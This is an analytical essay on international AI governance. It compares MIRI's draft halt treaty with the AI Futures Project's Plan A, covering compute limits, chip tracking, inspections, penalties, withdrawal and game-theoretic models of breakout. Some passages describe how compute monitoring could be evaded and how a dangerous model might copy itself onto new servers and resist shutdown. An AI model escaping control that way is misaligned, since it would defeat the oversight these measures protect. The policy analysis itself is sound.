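MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree completely about algorithms. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would stop people from publishing, teaching or funding prohibited research. If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and better algorithms keep cutting that requirement threefold a year, it would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in ten years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could train it in three days.

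Plan A would make companies publish their training code and algorithms so that outsiders can check whether a company is doing something dangerous. The paper argues that algorithms are unlikely to stay secret for long without surveillance of researchers. It also predicts that openness would slow progress, because a company gains less from an invention that its competitors can copy the same week. Most of the remaining progress would come from adding chips, which inspectors can count.

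Publishing the research would help anyone running a secret project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates how much it would help under three policies.

| Policy | Share of AI progress that leaks to secret projects | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Let selected auditors report what is relevant to safety | 24% | 40% |
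| Keep research and auditors sealed off | 7% | 0% |

These are one person's guesses, but the middle policy looks like a reasonable compromise for governments that trust the auditors. However, most of the safety benefit of openness depends on outsiders finding problems that official auditors missed, and nobody can reliably predict how often they would.

### What becomes of the leader's lead?

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead in AI. The United States would keep the models it had already trained, but both countries would train new ones under the same limit.

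The draft's rules would let China buy more AI chips now, but it would have to give up much of its hope of doing without American ones. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, so China could buy the Nvidia chips that Washington now withholds, provided they went into monitored data centres. But every sale or transfer of chip-making equipment would need the council's consent, even within one country, so Washington could veto new machines for China's own factories. The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips. Beijing might consider these terms worse than the present export controls.

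Plan A offers the follower more. Chinese companies could legally copy American methods, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, expects China to accept because it shares American fears and would prefer an enforced tie to defeat. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Beijing expects defeat. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity. The Plan A author answered that the United States would want a deal more if China caught up. That fits Aarne and Petrie's model, in which a country wants restraint more as its chance of winning falls.

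Neither proposal directly compensates the leader for its lead. But a follower that gains much more from an agreement than from racing could make concessions, such as accepting a smaller share of the world's chips, and still be better off.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a bargain of this kind. Japan accepted three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed. The ratio held for over a decade, but Japan came to resent it and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw. As China's industry grew, a fixed share of chips would probably come under the same strain.

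Under Plan A, rivals must agree on the balance between their economies as well as their AI. *Introducing Plan A* imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would be about nine times what it was at the start ((2.5/2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3), and the United States could overwhelm China without breaking any rule about AI training. The two countries would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones and let each other monitor them.

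### Why refuse inspectors if both sides want restraint?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why two governments that both want a limit may still fail to agree on inspections. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but what it reveals may also help a rival attack. An agreement is possible only if a state can safely give enough access to satisfy its rival. If it can't, it may refuse inspections even when it has no violation to hide.

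Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent for enforcing an agreement. UN inspectors had searched the country for banned weapons after the Gulf War of 1991, and the bombing targets included sites belonging to Saddam Hussein's security services. The next month, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors might see this as a reason to refuse.

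Even a small risk that inspections will expose a country to attack can put off the leader in a race. Suppose the leader values an agreement at 1 and victory at 1.5, has an 80% chance of winning, and sees a 20% chance that racing ends in catastrophe. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the leader does better to race if it thinks inspections add more than a 4% chance of a ruinous attack. A follower with a 20% chance of winning gets only 0.24 from racing and could tolerate a much larger risk, though the weaker side also tends to have more reason to fear an attack.

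START is the best evidence that rivals can solve this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991 and limited themselves to 6,000 warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. They exchanged diagrams and coordinates of their weapons sites, shared nearly all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Covers let inspectors count the warheads on a missile without seeing their design.

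These inspections gave an attacker little help. Satellites had already found the missile silos, and submarines at sea stayed hidden, so neither side could use what it learned to destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Counting warheads also revealed no technology worth copying.

Satellites can find the largest AI data centres, so declaring them reveals little, and inspectors can count chips much as they counted warheads. But inspectors also need to know what the chips are computing. An inspector who can see enough to rule out forbidden training might also see military plans, or steal a model's weights.

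AI has no equivalent of the submarine either, and both proposals deliberately make a country's chips easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues want to gather chips into declared sites partly so that other states could disable them if the owner broke the rules. START left each side able to survive a first strike, so it shows that rivals will admit foreign inspectors, but not that they will accept this kind of vulnerability. Each rival would still have nuclear weapons to deter an attack, which should make the risk easier to accept.

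Engineers can try to reduce the access inspectors need. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that tap a data centre's network cables. The operator hands over a digital fingerprint of each traffic record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. Inspectors pick records at random and check them on computers with no outside connection. Ideally, they learn only whether the operator described its work truthfully.

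### Military sites and hidden chips

Armies and intelligence agencies also own data centres, and these are the sites governments least want to open to inspection. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, though they concede that this might look unfair. How many chips an agreement can exempt depends on its compute limit. A thousand exempt H100s would matter a great deal if the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, but hardly at all if it were 10²⁷. A strict limit therefore requires more access to military sites.

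Rivals probably can't agree to regulate AI inside weapons. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons. A compute agreement could exclude drones and still limit the training of the largest models.

The MIRI draft would let a state that suspected a hidden data centre request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, which both sit on it, could each veto inspections of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Members never used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether a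 great power would comply. A veto under the MIRI draft would look suspicious, but Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that an innocent government might also use one to protect military secrets.

Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips from satellite images and the manufacturers' customer records. That would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate unaccounted for, whereas they expected open research to miss about a million.

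*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, or roughly 100,000 of those chips, which could exceed MIRI's limit within hours. Plan A treats this as less of a concern because openly developed AI would keep improving under the plan, so a secret project would have trouble overtaking it. Under a complete halt, a secret project would have no competition. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the estimates for secret projects are very uncertain.

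### Trusting a chip that somebody else designed

Devices that monitor chips help only if both governments trust them. Either might suspect that a device contains a back door, a hidden way to bypass a chip's controls or take it over. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip it sold in China. Nvidia said there were none. American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese device in an American data centre.

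Publishing the design would let experts from both countries look for flaws, but it wouldn't prove that the factory had followed the design. Inspectors could cut open a random sample of finished chips and compare them with it. If 1% of the chips had a back door, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At 2025 prices, 300 H100s cost about $9 million. If inspectors recognised a back door only half the time, they would need about 600 chips for the same chance of finding one. They might miss a subtle alteration to a modern chip altogether.

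Engineers from both countries could also design the device together, with each team checking the other's work. But both teams would then learn exactly where its weaknesses were.

Rivals would need less trust if they used overlapping parts, with each bloc supplying its own monitor for the same chip or cable. Inspectors would accept a report only if the two monitors' readings matched. A Chinese operator who wanted to fake a report would have to defeat the American monitor, even if it had already tampered with the Chinese one.

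The arrangement is more dangerous when the devices can control the chip rather than only report on it. If the chip needs permission from both devices to run, either government can switch it off, but if it needs permission from only one, either government can cheat. With a third device from a neutral country, and a rule that any two must agree, a government would have to control two devices to cheat or sabotage the chip. However, it might be harder to find a country that both Washington and Beijing trust than to build the device.

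Scher and colleagues list off-switches as a possible tool, but only the council could use them, so neither superpower could act alone. They also mention switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft. With devices that only report, neither country has to fear that the other will use them to shut down its clusters, which is another reason to prefer monitoring over locked chips, as Aarne and Petrie do.

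### Other countries and penalties

Scher and colleagues propose that member countries normally deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members, to stop developers there from catching up during a halt. Members would also need permission to sell non-members any chip at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre generation, which includes chips used in a lot of ordinary electronics. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision.

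The agreement offers poor terms to countries other than the United States and China, which could amend it between themselves and bind every member to the change. Other members could make suggestions and attend a conference every three years. Plan A would also give them almost no vote, but it would offer them data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth AI created. France or India might still object to rules that two other countries could rewrite.

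Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues point to its position on nuclear weapons as a possible model. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an arrangement with the United States. A similar arrangement might let Taiwanese factories accept inspection without settling who governs the island.

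Under the MIRI draft, a state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The draft justifies such action as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many lawyers would dispute that, because the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

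These penalties might stop a small country. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to strike back with. China and the United States have them, and each could veto a finding against itself. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have ruled out such a veto, but the Soviet Union rejected it. If China or the United States cheats, the only believable penalty is probably that the other starts racing again, so much depends on how quickly the other detects the cheating.

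### How would the agreement end?

An agreement could end because AI had become safe or because a country wanted to leave. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none that listed conditions for declaring its goal achieved. Most only say how a dissatisfied member can withdraw.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their limits once researchers have a record, over several years, of solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. That is hard to turn into a test that two governments would interpret the same way. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI model, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. But when a challenge was open to everyone, several people succeeded within five days. A time limit is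 much easier to verify, but reaching it wouldn't show whether AI is safe, and companies could prepare to race on the day it expired.

The proposals also differ on leaving early. Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre. Finke's concern is an outsider that suddenly starts to catch up. But a departing superpower would already have its data centres, and with a million H100s it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month.

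The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. During that time, the departing state must surrender or disable all its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Other countries may still attack it if it later tries to build superintelligence. A great power would hardly regard this as a right to leave. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not make it stop. In 2002, the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences because it wanted to build them.

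Plan A focuses more on what happens after a breakdown. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says the world might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as at the start, so the new race would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. Under Plan A, the United States would therefore build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither could defend its site, so each would destroy its chips as it left to keep the rival from taking them. Both would fall back on smaller reserves, sized in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

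Each side could then wreck much of the other's economy. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a country less dependent on AI chips might gain by setting off the destruction. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may never agree that an AI project has become dangerous, so each government would have to worry about being punished by mistake. This objection is serious because Plan A expects AI to do most of the work in the economy by the mid-2030s. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host the sites.

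Rodriguez and Cox report a 5–20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says the plan's individual authors put the chance at 3–15%, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan's politics to a fairy tale.

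The authors also give the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously deteriorating within ten years. Combined with the 5–20% estimate, this implies only a 2.5–10% chance that governments adopt such a plan and keep it largely intact for a decade. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the deal or is on course to do so. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

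A 50% risk of an agreement failing within ten years is equivalent to a risk of 6.7% a year. At that rate, it has a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30, which is a problem for MIRI's proposal to halt for decades. Some treaties have done better. START and its successors limited American and Russian nuclear forces from 1994 until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. But the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left.

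### Abuse of power and lost benefits

A system that can monitor every large data centre could also help a government monitor its citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the current course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the claim that tracking chips for Plan A would create an Orwellian dystopia.

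The reply is persuasive about where chips are, but less so about how people use them. *Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that monitors under Plan A could read what passes through AI models. The plan would guarantee that nobody keeps customers' conversations, but only for computing capacity of at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It would give a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for up to 100 million H100-equivalents and none for up to 100 billion more, so only about 0.1% of the permitted capacity would have any guarantee. A Plan A author responded that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that its openness would make abuse harder to hide. But the two governments responsible for protecting this privacy could agree to stop doing so.

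The other main objection is that a halt would delay cures and economic growth. MIRI's draft allows existing models to keep running and encourages AI for particular tasks such as diagnosing disease. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would change society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. Under Plan A, he and his colleagues expect economies to grow by about 85% a year by 2032–33, so that slowdown would sacrifice little growth. But they also expect only 8% of Americans to have paid jobs by 2036–37, and people who lost their jobs would be unlikely to see the plan as cautious.

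Those forecasts assume that AI is close to transforming the economy. *Introducing Plan A* says its argument is wrong if AI is only on track to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. In that case, a halt would do less harm than critics fear, but governments would also have much less reason to want one.

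## Can governments wait for agreement on the danger before they prepare?

Barnett thinks a government that doubts the danger and waits for clearer evidence may lose its ability to act. While officials deliberate, chips spread to more owners, algorithms improve and companies train models that nobody can take back. Barnett therefore thinks governments should act now to protect their ability to restrain AI, even if they never use it.

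### What waiting can destroy

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take the option away, in four groups, and judges how easily a government could undo each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to undo | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tricks that fool the monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including models that improve by running for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research | |
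| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can keep itself running | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; shifts in world power | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; lack of credible penalties |

Governments lose track of chips gradually. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere keeps growing, and a small share of a very large stock can be enough for a forbidden training run. A state that expected a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand. New production is easier to track because a different way of making chips would probably take decades to mature. If somebody found a way to fool the monitors, inspectors could still require owners to switch off their chips. Barnett therefore considers this problem reversible, though the owners would lose the use of their existing models.

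Training thresholds fail when developers can train a dangerous model without a large, monitored cluster. They might split one training run across many small sites, each below the size limit. Governments could respond by restricting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each step means monitoring more people. Better algorithms also reduce the need for large clusters, and they are harder to counter because governments can't remove knowledge that researchers already have. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, controlling compute would be hopeless.

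All three developments in the dangerous-models group are almost impossible to undo. During ordinary training, developers spread the weights over many chips and save regular snapshots, so nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to monitor inference too. A model that could copy itself onto new servers and find its own computing power would be worse still. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, and warns that even those might fail.

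The strongest argument against waiting is that only one of the ten technical obstacles is reversible, compared with three of the five political ones. A government can change its mind about inspections after a bad accident, but it still won't know where to find the chips it has lost track of.

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, though, and Barnett admits that nobody can say beforehand where the points of no return are. A government therefore can't be sure that it has time to wait, or that it still has time to prepare.

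### Do chips still matter enough to count?

Evidence from December 2026 suggests that training thresholds are already weakening. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

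About 7,900 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and satellites might miss a cluster of that size. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed most of the year's Claude models, while MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably still have ruled them out.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-defined tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. METR's best guess was that AI was helping with the research.

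Estimates of how much compute better algorithms save vary widely, from 3 to 60 times a year in Barnett's range. The lowest comes from research covering 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6 times a year, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today takes 10²⁴ |
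|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 years 2 months |
| 6 times | 2 years 7 months |
| 16 times | 1 year 8 months |
| 60 times | 1 year 1 month |

The highest figures are doubtful. One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected on the LessWrong forum that they depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. But even if progress is only sixfold a year, MIRI's limit would keep today's leading capabilities out of reach for less than three years unless the agreement also slowed research.

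On the same forum, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Kaplan's figure really bad news for most agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A would publish algorithms on the assumption that monitors watch every cluster big enough to exploit them, which now looks weaker. Another user replied that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶.

Kaplan's evidence supports Barnett's claim that time to act is running out, but it also weakens the case for Barnett's remedy, since counting chips achieves less if training runs need fewer of them. Chips still matter because developers also need them for the experiments that lead up to a training run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on chips would therefore slow the discovery of better methods even if it could no longer prevent a particular training run. It would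 do much less to slow a state that copied its methods from published papers or stole them.

Negotiators could limit pretraining loss instead of compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks loss is a much better guide than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from greater efficiency. Kaplan objects that loss misses whatever a model learns in later training. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3 model. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 137 on a capability index against o3's 149, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

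Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability tests, outside auditors stationed in companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, would keep a compute threshold in regulation but lower it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. He pointed out that the higher threshold did not cover the Hugging Face incident, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

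Audits and capability tests may suit a national regulator, but they are a problem for rival countries because they require someone inside the company with access to its models.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

An agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time after both sides have signed. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in which neither country improves its best AI but both keep adding chips.

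The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so catching up takes longer than six months. In a simplified version of the model,

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ,

where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. In the simplified version, that makes δ about 0.13 and δG/a about 3.9.

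New chips increase a. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. After two years, the follower's own research would be four times as fast. Replacing 3.9 with 3.9/4 in the formula gives a catch-up time of about five months. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 5.74 months. The leader's response window has halved, even though the gap between the two countries looks the same as on the day they signed.

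In Gan's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a race at 1 and its own breakout, if nobody answers it, at 3.2. If monitors catch a cheating country in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. If the probability of being caught in time is p, a country that cheats can expect p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2. Restraint is at least as good as cheating once p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

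Suppose monitors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m times a month. The probability of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same probability. But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a reduction greater than 1.5, the amount by which the payoff from restraint exceeds the payoff from racing. So m can't be higher than 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest window at which both countries still accept the deal, which Gan calls the critical window, is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

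| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring | Better than racing, worth 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 | No |

In Gan's model, cooperation holds until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would shrink to 3.45 months and cooperation would hold for as long as the game applies, which is through month 31.8. A breakout after that would come too late to overtake the leader before the pause ends at month 36. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start.

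Other terms also change when cooperation ends. If the leader takes two months to restart its programme, it ends at month 10.9. If both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because restraint becomes safer and therefore worth more.

All these dates depend on assumptions. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgments. Gan also chose the cost of monitoring, the growth of compute and the payoffs, and admits that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The window for a breakout by the leader is fixed at 12 months. The model treats the follower overtaking the paused leader as decisive, but under its own figures a leader that ignored the breakout for all 36 months would still reach the final milestone first. It also assumes that a cheat can use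 its whole normal research programme. If inspectors had located most of the chips, a secret project would have far fewer, and the leader would have longer to respond.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some outside support for the starting point. It puts China six or seven months behind American companies, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if China couldn't follow them closely. These figures don't measure the same thing as Gan's catch-up time, but they suggest that Chinese developers gain a lot from following.

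It would be misleading to treat month 18.9 as a forecast, but the direction of the result is sturdier than the date.

 

The result is most sensitive to monitoring costs and how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the number of chips stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling. A halt meant to last decades, like the one MIRI proposes, would therefore need a cap on chip output, which MIRI's draft leaves optional.

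Rivals with similar amounts of compute have less time to respond. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too short for an agreement to begin at Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, though one could still begin at half that cost. A leader that waits until its rival has nearly caught up may be more willing to sign, as in Aarne and Petrie's model, but the agreement will be harder to police.

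Greater fear of catastrophe doesn't always make cooperation easier either. Gan also tries a scenario in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that discovered a breakout would rather tolerate it than resume racing, so its threat to race wouldn't deter anyone. Cooperation becomes possible only in month 6.1, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and it ends in month 10.4.

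### What can start now

Before they agree about the danger, governments can work on cheaper monitoring and quicker responses, and they can count chips. Scher and colleagues would begin the count by requiring owners to report their chips, and officials would compare those reports with manufacturers' sales records. Under their proposal, data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are and have monitoring equipment installed, while owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to shared sites. Intelligence agencies could estimate other countries' stocks in advance and later compare a rival's declaration with their estimate.

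Verification tools would take years to develop. Friedman notes that Plan A goes from immature prototypes to mutual inspections and an accounting of nearly all compute in about three years, although the project's own assessment lists much of the core work as not started or behind schedule. Three years from now is the end of 2029, a year after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

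Companies could give governments some of that time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, have auditors check the figures, and then limit the share that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI-driven progress by a year. Anthropic published a first snapshot of its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to let outside evaluators verify such numbers and report incidents. The auditors would gain experience that treaty inspectors will need.

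Such audits have limits even among people who trust each other. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. A rival government would presumably see less.

Incident reporting is the quickest measure, as the White House's same-day rule in October showed. Barnett would also protect whistleblowers and perhaps add resident inspectors, like those the American nuclear regulator places at power plants.

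An appendix to the MIRI draft arranges steps like these into six stages. Scher and colleagues call this sequence a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, and give no dates. The table's last column is a judgment of how much the two governments would have to agree on first.

| Stage | What happens | Agreement needed about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and China promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and researching verification | Very little |
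| 2 | They set up secure channels, exchange yearly confidential lists of powerful systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs | That surprises are dangerous |
| 3 | They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways to verify how chips are used | That more capable AI is itself dangerous, or that a race is |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect | The same |
| 5 | Researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely | What would count as safe |
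| 6 | The world builds it, with safeguards | That the safeguards work |

The incident channel announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. Two governments can reach that stage just to avoid misreading each other, which is worthwhile even if AI turns out to be safe. In the third stage they start negotiating over giving up things they want, and good communication won't settle those negotiations.

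### Readiness and political will

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that it treats an agreement that can be verified as if it were politically feasible. Inspectors can find out whether a state is complying, but they can't give it a reason to keep complying as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Washington may reject terms that let Chinese companies catch up, and Beijing would see terms that preserve the American lead as containment. Better monitoring won't produce an agreement if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both governments.

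Friedman also doubts that learning about the danger would be enough to persuade Beijing. Chinese leaders might understand it and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. A frightened government also can't suddenly do everything a plan requires. China is good at directing factories and building power plants but has little experience opening military-linked work to auditors. The United States has independent experts and courts, but it can't easily order private companies to rearrange their data centres.

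After Chernobyl, states refused to make safety standards binding even though the texts were ready, which fits this objection. But cost is sometimes the obstacle, and preparation can reduce it. In Gan's model, cheaper monitoring makes an agreement possible between near-equals who would otherwise refuse. Friedman also supports early work, including verification research, crisis hotlines, common tests for catastrophic capabilities and limited access to declared civilian data centres. These measures are close to MIRI's first two stages.

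### Controls that only one side builds

Barnett's recommendations include export controls on chip-making equipment, a stronger campaign against smuggling, and chips that must report their location to work. Beijing would see these as more of the chip controls it already resents.

Barnett wants chip production to stay concentrated and rivals to accept inspections. Controls would work against both aims if they pushed China to build its own supply chain and convinced it that monitoring would be used against it.

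The US government may also never decide that its lead over China is large enough for it to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. American policy seemed to imply that a bigger lead is always better. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat and stay ahead, because Chinese developers would have less American progress to follow. If that is right, the US government has less reason to insist on tighter controls first.

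Reciprocal measures would be easier to defend. Both countries could share the locations of their largest data centres, as Barnett and Scher and colleagues suggest, and avoid building secret ones. Friedman would offer China conditional relief from export controls in return for openness. Washington would have to accept some risk that China took the chips and later stopped cooperating, so it would make sense to start with concessions it could withdraw.

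### If the controls prove needless

Early controls could also do harm at home. Someone could track where people are computing if chips report their location, and could shut chips off if they need permission to run. Barnett would discourage direct sales to small buyers and have them rent from large cloud companies instead. That would make chips easier to track but also strengthen some of the companies whose lobbying Barnett worries about.

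The danger might turn out to be small, or governments might find another way to deal with it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will one day want to restrain AI, and a 25% chance that early preparation would then determine whether they succeed. Preparing is worthwhile if failure would do more than 20 times as much damage as preparation costs (1/(0.2 × 0.25) = 20). Someone who thinks better algorithms have made chip controls nearly useless might lower the second probability to 2%, and the damage would then have to be more than 250 times the cost.

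A register of large data centres imposes a small enough burden to pass either test if the feared outcome is a real catastrophe. Remote off-switches are harder to justify because a government or a thief could misuse them. A later government could also abolish a register within months, whereas locks built into millions of chips would remain until owners replaced the hardware.
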